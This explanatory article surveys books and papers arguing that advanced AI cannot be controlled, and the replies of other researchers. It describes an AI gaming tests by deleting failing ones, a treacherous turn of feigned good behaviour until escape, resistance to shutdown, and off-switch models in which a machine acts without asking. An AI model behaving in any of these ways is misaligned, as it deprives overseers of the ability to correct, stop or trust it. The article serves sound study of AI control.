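# Books by AI researchers arguing that advanced AI cannot be controlled: their claims and how other experts have answered

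## Which books say that advanced AI cannot be controlled, and what do they mean by "control"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds, such as playing chess, translating or writing software. The question of how people would direct a machine that outthought them is nearly as old as the field. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both wrote about it in the middle of the twentieth century. It is now called the control problem, and it is the subject of several books for general readers.

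Four of those books make most of the argument. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describe the danger at length but hold that people may be able to deal with it. *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) are blunter and state their conclusions in their titles. Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the first, teaches computer engineering at the University of Louisville. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the second. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for over two decades, and Soares is its president.

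| Book | Author's field | Year | Publisher | Intended reader | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Philosophy | 2014 | Oxford University Press | Academics and patient general readers | A superintelligence could end human control of the future, so people must solve the control problem before anyone builds one. |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | Computer science | 2019 | Viking | General readers | The usual way of building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective, is unsafe, and a different design could keep people in charge. |
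| Yampolskiy, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* | Computer science and engineering | 2024 | Chapman & Hall | AI professionals and general readers | People can never fully control an AI more intelligent than they are. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | AI alignment research | 2025 | Little, Brown | General readers | A superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. |

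Journalists and policy writers have written similar books, including James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023) and Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026). Technology journalist Kevin Roose also has a new book about the race to superintelligence, which he discussed in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*.

### What the words mean

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms every human at almost every mental task. The chess program Stockfish beats all human players but is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. A system with the same lead over people in physics, engineering, persuasion and military planning would be a superintelligence.

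Writers differ somewhat on how capable a machine they have in mind. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, quotes the book as describing both a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and a machine "smarter than humanity collectively". The second description is much more demanding, because a machine that was only better than each individual person might still lose to eight billion people who had noticed it and were working against it.

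Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, a long paper arguing for uncontrollability, concentrates on a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. He chooses this system because it is the worst case, as a cryptographer would. He calls a program that plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable because people can check it line by line, so "uncontrollable" in the book's title does not apply to all software. A method that controlled the hardest system would presumably control easier ones too, but a proof that no method controls the hardest system would not settle whether easier ones can be controlled. Yampolskiy leaves those to future work. He argues that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but this is a forecast about what people will build, not a result proved by a theorem.

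Control means people's lasting ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. A warehouse manager controls a robot if she can tell it what to fetch, fix it when it fetches the wrong thing, and switch it off. For her control to be lasting, she must still be able to do all this if the robot becomes smarter than she is.

Yampolskiy collected nearly forty published definitions of the control problem and related concepts, and they differ in what they require. One requires AIs that "will not do nasty things", while another requires systems of any intelligence to stay "strictly under human control". An AI that ran human affairs kindly but took no orders would meet the first requirement but not the second. A third defines "AI control" as making sure that systems try to do the right thing, which most writers call alignment.

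Yampolskiy asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He adds that, where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is a very high standard, since nobody can rule out failure even in an airliner or a power station. A reader who would accept an airliner's level of safety for AI could agree with much of his reasoning but not his conclusion. He would reply that an airliner's failure does not end the species. That would explain why people need more control over AI, but it would not establish how much control is possible.

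Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. For example, if a company wants a coding assistant to repair a faulty program, and the assistant deletes the tests that the program was failing, the assistant is misaligned. It pursued a goal close to the intended one, stopping the test failures, but left the program as faulty as before.

There have been attempts to say this exactly. Yampolskiy quotes one by the researcher Gordon Worley, which uses utility functions, i.e. rules that give each outcome a number, higher for outcomes an agent likes better. Write h for the human's function and a for the AI's. The AI is aligned with the human over a set of outcomes if, for every pair x and y in the set,

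h(x) ≤ h(y) implies a(x) ≤ a(y).

Under this formula, whenever the human likes y at least as much as x, so does the AI. This captures less than it seems to. An AI that rated every outcome equally would satisfy the formula, although it would have no reason to do anything for anyone. The formula also forces the AI to be indifferent wherever the human is, and Worley had wanted to leave the AI free in those cases. He then gave a looser statement, which requires that the AI learn the human's values and that the human know enough about the AI to believe it shares them. The second requirement matters because an AI might be aligned without anyone being able to tell, and then its makers would have no good reason to switch it on.

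Control and alignment are different, and an AI system can have one without the other. Yampolskiy uses the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car stops immediately in the fast lane, it is under the passenger's control but may get the passenger killed. If its software classifies the passenger as confused and it ignores the order and drives to a hospital, it may serve the passenger's interests very well, but the passenger no longer controls it.

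The two blunter books make different claims. Chapman & Hall's parent company, Taylor & Francis, announced Yampolskiy's book under the headline *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*. In the announcement, he says that with a value-aligned AI "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both". In his view, even a perfectly aligned AI would leave people like babies, looked after but not in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI with the wrong goals. A benevolent AI that didn't take orders would confirm Yampolskiy's thesis but refute the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

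Bostrom divided methods of control into two kinds, and most later writers have kept his division. Capability control limits what an AI can do. A shop does this to its cashier when it locks the till and points a camera at it. For an AI, the methods include running it on an isolated computer, fitting an off switch, and setting tripwires that shut it down when it does something suspicious. Motivation control shapes the AI's goals, largely through training, so that nobody needs to restrain it. The equivalent for the shop is taking care to hire an honest cashier.

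Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is a temporary measure at best. Kraus gives it more credit, and suggests that companies guard their models against theft more closely and have cheap language models read an AI's messages and outputs for signs of malice. The two views are compatible, because capability control that lasts a few years is worth a lot, but only if someone uses that time to work out how to make the AI friendly. So the disagreement between the books is mainly about whether anyone will get motivation control to work.

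### How strong is the claim?

"Impossible", like "control", can mean different things. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished two senses. In the first, someone has proved from stated axioms that a thing cannot happen. His example is a perpetual motion machine made of gears, which people can prove impossible because they understand gears. In the second, the speaker means "I can't see any way to do that", which may change as the speaker learns more. Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used the word in the second sense, and that he had at first ignored the problem of making an AI friendly because it looked obviously impossible.

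With this in hand one can pull apart three claims that often travel under one name.

Yampolskiy makes the boldest claim, that control is impossible in principle. His 2020 paper quotes Yudkowsky's two senses of "impossible" and tries to establish the first, with mathematical proofs where he can find them. In the publisher's announcement, he says of a safe design for superintelligence that "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist". One working design, even on paper, would refute this. Yudkowsky had warned against such claims years before, in a passage that Yampolskiy reproduces. He argued that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice.

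Yampolskiy sometimes claims less. The headline of the announcement says only that nobody has proved control to be possible. That is true but much weaker, because engineers build most things without such a proof. The 2020 paper states that the control problem is not solvable, but about a page later it states that the problem's status is not known "with any degree of confidence". In the announcement, he also accepts that people could trade some capability for some control, and could make AI safer in proportion to their effort. Whether or not his arguments support it, the most defensible reading is that he thinks complete and permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, but partial control of lesser systems may be possible.

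Yudkowsky and Soares claim that advanced AI cannot be controlled with present methods and knowledge. They leave this condition out of their book's title but include it in the central sentence, which Kraus quotes: everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and on anything like the present understanding of AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject by a group of MIRI writers that includes Yudkowsky and Soares, attaches the same condition and calls extinction the "expected outcome".

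Yudkowsky does not claim that the problem is impossible in principle. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he says that none of the difficulties listed would be impossible for ordinary human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the hundred years. But given three hundred years and no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, the authors expect that humanity would very likely settle on a wrong answer. On their view, then, extra time does little to make up for losing the chance to fail and try again.

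This book is at least as pessimistic as Yampolskiy's, although it makes a weaker claim about whether control is possible. Yampolskiy thinks control is impossible but says the outcome "could be prosperity or extinction". Yudkowsky thinks it is possible in principle, yet he wrote in 2022 that survival was "unattainable" because he expected humanity neither to solve the problem nor to try very hard. In the older passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky had already guessed that the most likely case was a solvable problem that nobody would get around to solving in time.

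Yudkowsky's position had not softened by August 2026, when he debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution and formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. The forum user gustaf (2026) transcribed the debate in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions", or of anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as techniques, so answering it would take more than a new method; someone would also have to adopt the method and use it carefully.

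Bostrom and Russell make the most modest of the three claims, that control is unsolved and may be solvable. Bostrom wants the work done before the machine exists, and Russell proposes a design. People who hold this position today are not necessarily optimistic. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. As Patel (2026) summarizes it in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while rapidly improving one another. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that hope in their book, arguing that an AI able to find the solution would already be too intelligent and too dangerous to trust. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to contribute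 useful ideas and still safe enough to use.

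## What did Bostrom and Russell argue, and how were they answered?

Others had briefly raised the worry long before Bostrom and Russell wrote books about it. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that once machines had started to think, people should expect them to take control at some stage. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a radio talk from the same year, in which he imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 1960 Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that if people could not interfere with a machine once it was running, they had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could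 do the same in turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom broke the worry into premises that critics could dispute one at a time. He defended two in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and added a third in *Superintelligence* (2014).

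The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else (an instrumental goal). An extremely intelligent machine might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

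Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This is his answer to many people's first reaction, that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would see that counting sand is pointless. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he does not care at all about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a machine could plan superbly without being able to grasp them.

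The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. *General Purpose Intelligence*, by Armstrong, defends a narrower version of it, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. But the danger depends on which minds engineers will build. Bostrom thought that a machine that cared only about pi would probably be easier to build than one that cared about human welfare. He made that claim before anyone had trained a large language model on a good part of what people have written. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who previewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, accepted much of their warning but doubts the strong forms of the thesis, on which their case relies. He compares it to the belief that having a PhD makes nobody less likely to become a Nazi, and he did not know whether an AI's goals would be independent of its abilities "in the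 sense that will matter in practice".

Bostrom's other premise from 2012 is instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to survive, gain resources and resist attempts to change it. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even without a fear of death. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving the goal is more basic than survival, because a program can copy itself and doesn't need any particular copy to survive as long as the remaining copies keep its goal. Greater intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy would also help the machine calculate more digits.

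Bostrom argues that giving a machine a modest goal may not make it safer. He considers a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine will keep checking unless doing so has a downside for it or it has something better to do.

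Bostrom qualified this claim more carefully than many people who repeat it. An agent that needs partners may change its own goals so that they can trust it. One that arrives later than its equals may find nothing left to take, and one without advanced technology may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort. So the claim applies most strongly to a superintelligence without rivals.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also points out that "survival helps with most goals" does not imply "most agents will try to survive". An agent may have many final goals at once, and survival may serve one while harming another. A machine with the goals of calculating pi and respecting people's wishes would have a reason to stay on and a reason to let them switch it off, and Bostrom's claim does not determine which reason would be stronger. The argument for catastrophe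 also requires the machine to resist people even when its actions would destroy humanity, which would defeat many goals. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. The dispute then becomes whether engineers can reliably give a machine even a modest concern for people, because Bostrom's conclusion stands if they can't.

*Superintelligence* then explains why an AI's makers might not notice that it had the wrong goal. The 2012 article outlines the idea with a machine that calculates pi. The machine may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits, but its behaviour would take "a sinister turn" once destroying them would yield more. The book calls this the treacherous turn and explains why it makes testing unreliable. A weak AI with the wrong goal can work out that its makers will retrain it or shut it down if it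 misbehaves, so its best plan is to behave well until they can no longer stop it. An AI with the right goal will also behave well, so a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI has the right goal.

A treacherous turn requires the AI to learn to hide its aims before it first acts on them. A less skilled system would act too early and fail, giving its makers a warning. People who expect AI to improve gradually therefore have more reason to hope for such early failures.

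### Russell's diagnosis and remedy

Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, blames the way his field builds machines. Researchers choose an objective, write it down, and build a machine that pursues it as well as it can. In *Human Compatible* he argues that this is a mistake, because people cannot state everything they care about, and a wrong objective does more damage the more capable the machine is. King Midas made the same kind of mistake when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved. Russell often says that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," meaning that a machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to protect itself from the person who could correct the objective.

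Russell's remedy has three principles, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. That behavior includes reaching for the off switch, so the machine can learn from it. Russell regards the off-switch case as "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems", in a passage from his book that Neth quotes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025).

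Suppose a machine can take an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The machine can also defer to its owner by proposing the action and waiting. If she judges correctly, she will approve the action when it is good and press the off switch when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. A machine whose only goal is to serve her interests will therefore defer, and it has no reason to disable the switch, because she will only press it when the action would have hurt her.

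Now suppose the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, and the owner is wrong one time in five. The expected value of acting is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the machine defers, she will approve a good action four times in five and a bad one one time in five, so the expected value of deferring is 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4. By its own estimate, the machine serves her better if it acts without asking.

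| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Owner's judgement | Acting | Switching off | Deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always right | −2 | 0 | 6 | Defer |
| 60% | Wrong one time in five | −2 | 0 | 3.2 | Defer |
| 95% | Always right | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | Defer |
| 95% | Wrong one time in five | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 | Act |

In this example, the machine's confidence and the owner's fallibility together stop it from deferring, but neither would alone. The confident machine would defer only if the owner were wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

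Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, proved the general result. Write U for the value of the action to the person, and Δ for the value of deferring minus the value of the machine's next best choice. If the person always judges correctly, then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }.

The left-hand term is the benefit the machine would miss by switching itself off, and the right-hand term is the harm it would risk by acting. In the 60% example these are 6 and 8, so Δ is 6. Neither term can be negative, so the machine never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

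For people who make mistakes, they assume that errors become rarer as the stakes rise. That is more generous to the owner than a flat one in five, but it makes little difference here. If she errs one time in five over a gain of 10, then under their formula she errs one time in seventeen over a loss of 20. Deferring is then worth about 7.5, still less than 8.5. When the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²,

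Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how quickly this rises as the action gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty about her interests gives the machine a reason to defer, which grows in proportion to how well her choices track those interests. The machine has less reason to defer if it expects the action to be very good or very bad for her. A machine that is certain what a person wants will defer only if she never errs.

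This is sometimes what people would want. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer her a big red off switch. But a superintelligence might see all adults as toddlers, and the same reasoning would then remove the switch when people most wanted it. Making the machine completely uncertain about what people want would not solve this, because it could not then pick out a useful action to propose. In the model, this problem grows as the machine has more actions to choose from.

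### When a helpful machine does not defer

Russell's result from the off-switch game assumes a machine that already aims at the person's good. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting a machine to aim at this is a difficult open problem. This is the most serious limitation of the result, because Bostrom's argument is about machines that have ended up with some other goal. The off-switch game describes what engineers should aim for, but they still need a way to train a real system to behave that way.

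Even a machine that wants to help may not defer to people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of human error. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Ryan Carey's result that a machine that starts with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or rationality can go on resisting correction, even within the framework that should prevent it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that if the machine can learn about the person's preferences in some other way, it may do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide.

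Neth disputes the assumption that the machine will choose to learn. The off-switch result resembles a 1967 theorem by Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion. He proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility can never expect to lose by taking free information before it decides. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain to revise its probabilities correctly. Exact revision is so hard to compute that real machines will at best approximate it, and a machine that takes this into account can have good reason to refuse information. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, can also have good reason to refuse it, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

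Neth's other objection is that the machine may misread the person. In *Human Compatible*, an assistant called Rob wonders whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking is then worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. Neth changes the range to −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she will like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask. But with even a 2% chance of mishearing a yes as a no, or a no as a yes, Rob would do better to book without asking.

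The owner in these examples knows at least as much as the machine about whether the action is good, but a superintelligence would know more than its owner. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, models cases where each side has information that the other lacks. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files that is equally likely to suit the old or the new version of the owner's operating system. The AI can see which version the code suits but not which version the owner has, while the owner knows which version she has but cannot inspect the code.

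| Owner's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the owner's best policy is to approve when she has the new system and refuse when she has the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the AI runs old-version code without asking, since that can do little harm, and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an AI that completely shares the goals of a perfectly rational owner does best by sometimes acting without asking her.

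The natural remedy is to let the AI tell the owner what it has seen. If it can tell her everything, it can always defer, and in this example the pair would average 2. But a superintelligence could hardly tell people everything it knew, and Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make an AI defer less often than it would with no communication. The same can happen when the owner knows more to begin with. In a version with three operating systems, the AI always asks when she knows only roughly which one she has, but stops asking about some code when she knows exactly. These small games show that giving people more information can make an AI defer less, but they do not show how often real systems would behave this way.

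Other researchers have tried to explain or prevent resistance without relying on the machine's uncertainty. Thorstad reviews a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that has no preference about tampering with its shutdown button for its own sake. Such an agent will protect the button or press it, depending on which outcome it prefers. Thorstad replies, much as Russell would, that an urgent request to stop is evidence that something is badly wrong, which may change the agent's preference. He also criticizes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár on which resistance is likely in unfamiliar situations, because it assumes that an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. By that reasoning, a person who had learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one.

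Thornley and others have trained simple agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so that they gain nothing by resisting shutdown. Thorstad objects that such an agent will also pass up a longer run in which it could do much more good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps Russell's framework but makes the shutdown command part of the message the person sends. Among other things, it requires that the machine's ranking of outcomes not depend on its ranking of shutdown choices, or vice versa.

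### How other AI researchers replied

Early critics mostly ignored the mathematics and asked whether the danger deserved attention. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had a professional association ask 193 of its fellows when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni reported this in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

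Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni's poll had not asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to find Etzioni counting him among the unworried. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and they replied that by this logic people should also ignore climate change. They added that the argument in *Superintelligence* expressly does not depend on a breakthrough being near. Bostrom's own survey of the most-cited AI researchers had asked about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about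 risk should rest on data. His poll is good evidence about when researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence. Later, larger surveys have asked directly about extinction.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals try to dominate others. Russell answered that autumn in an online discussion, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution is for the robot to press the button. It needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so, and Russell called this "a simple mathematical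 observation".

LeCun did not dispute the mathematics but raised three objections. The robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. Only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. And designers could add new terms to the objective as they discovered bad behaviour. Bostrom's article already contains answers to the first and third objections. A robot could go on checking that it had delivered the coffee, like the machine with its 32 paperclips, and a machine built to preserve its present goal would have a reason to stop anyone changing it. LeCun's point about foolish designers is harder to dismiss. Russell had shown what follows from one particular objective, but not whether competent engineers would choose that objective or fail to correct it while the machine was still weak. Russell doubts that anyone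 could list all the necessary safeguards in advance, while LeCun expected engineers to find them by trial and error, as they had with other machines.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questioned the idea of superintelligence itself in a *New York Times* essay that autumn. She argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated whole that includes emotions, desires and common sense, and that nobody should assume a machine could surpass it in general while lacking common sense about what people want. Current language models partly support her view, since they usually understand what a request means rather than taking it literally. This makes it less likely that a machine will cause a disaster by misunderstanding its orders. It is weaker evidence against the orthogonality thesis, because a machine could understand what people want without caring about it.

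Bostrom and Russell both still take the danger seriously, but they have moved in different directions. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for if superintelligence went well. In a 2026 paper on when to build it, he compared the project to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without medical advances that a superintelligence might bring. Russell still works on machines that are uncertain about human preferences, and in a paper with Garber and colleagues he looked for cases where this remedy of his fails. He has also asked governments to intervene. In October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

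## Why does Yampolskiy say that control is impossible in principle?

Yampolskiy thinks that the control problem has no solution, whereas Bostrom and Russell thought that people might solve it. His book (Yampolskiy, 2024) grew out of papers he had been publishing since 2016, and it covers unpredictability, unexplainability and unverifiability before turning to uncontrollability in the sixth chapter. He argues that to control a machine, people must foresee what it will do, understand why it does it, and check that it is safe, and that they could do none of these perfectly with a superintelligence.

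Most of Yampolskiy's arguments, where they work, rule out only perfect control. His warning against building a superintelligence at all needs two more premises. One is that whoever wants to build it must first prove that control is possible. The other is that partial safety is worthless when extinction is at stake.

### Foresight, explanation and checking

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently what a system will do, even when they know its final goals. If a superintelligence is unpredictable, nobody can vet its actions in advance. His proof that it is unpredictable works by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any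 person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

At most, this shows that nobody could predict every decision. People might still predict many of them, or know something that is true of all of them. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and that it would never move a rook diagonally, because the program considered only legal moves. Control depends mainly on knowing that a machine will never do certain things. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and a colleague, Herreshoff, who thought that people might predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. Yampolskiy himself concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible but does not rule out safer AI.

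Chess makes the engineers' case look stronger than it is, though, because its rules specify every possible move, and nobody has such a list for the physical world or for human psychology. Yampolskiy borrows a term from MIRI, "strong cognitive uncontainability", to describe an agent that knows facts people don't and uses them in strategies that people would not recognize beforehand as likely to succeed. Someone in the tenth century, for example, could not have written a useful list of actions to forbid people in the twentieth century from taking. This argument is a better reason for worry than the proof, but it rests on experience, so it cannot show that control is impossible.

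*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines the next two terms. A decision is unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. It is incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it. These definitions are nearly equivalent, although the first term is meant to describe the AI's limits and the second the listener's.

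Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that decides mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. If the bank gives a rejected applicant all hundred facts and the network's weights, she learns nothing useful. If it gives her only the two most important facts, she understands the explanation, but it is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

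To show that some decisions must be like this, Yampolskiy uses a theorem about data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits, but only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1

shorter strings, counting the empty one. With N = 3, there are eight strings and seven shorter ones. So no method can give every string a shorter version of its own from which people could recover the original. Yampolskiy treats a decision, together with the model and data behind it, as such a string. Some decisions would then have no accurate explanation shorter than the whole model.

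The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that the decisions people care about are among the incompressible ones. Incompressible strings have no pattern, and a network that judges mortgages well has presumably found some. The applicant also does not need a lossless explanation. She wants to know what would have changed the decision, and the bank can test the two-fact explanation by varying the other 98 facts and counting how often the decision changes. Yampolskiy advises against limiting an AI to decisions it can explain, because it would sometimes pass up the best one, but many people would gladly accept that.

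His point about the listener is harder to answer. An ideal explanation would prove that the decision was right, as a chess program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. A superintelligence's proof might be too long or too complex for anyone to follow. When a small child asks where babies come from, adults simplify the answer or talk about storks, and Yampolskiy expects the gap in understanding between a superintelligence and people to be wider. A superintelligence could also choose whichever explanation best manipulated the listener. People would then struggle to find the cause of a failure, or to notice if a machine whose answers they had learned to accept began giving false ones.

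In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that nobody can be completely certain that a program is correct. He calls anything that checks a proof or a program a verifier, whether it is a mathematician, a whole profession or a piece of software. Verifiers make mistakes, so each one needs another to check it, and the chain usually ends with a single fallible person.

People can still come very close to certainty. If each checker misses a given error one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, six checkers will all miss it one time in a million. Real checkers share blind spots, so the true chance of a miss would be higher. But Yampolskiy himself writes that probabilistic verification should give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". The chain of verifiers is just as long for simple programs, including the tic-tac-toe program that he calls fully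 controllable, so it can't be what makes a superintelligence uncontrollable.

Yampolskiy's more specific reason for treating AI differently is that a learning system will meet situations its designers never imagined and so cannot test for. From this he proposes that capability and control are related like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, where greater precision about one means less about the other. This remains an analogy, because he offers no equivalent of the exact inequality that physicists have for position and momentum.

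### The car that is told to stop

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the journal version of his 2020 paper. He illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | The passenger, to the letter |
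| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | The passenger, with some common sense from the car |
| Aligned | Guesses that she wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop | The car, from its idea of what she wants |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because she could use a workout | The car |

He sets out to prove that none of the four can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty.

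Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false", in which someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey only by disobeying, but if it disobeys, it has broken the order. Yampolskiy concludes that the AI is uncontrolled either way.

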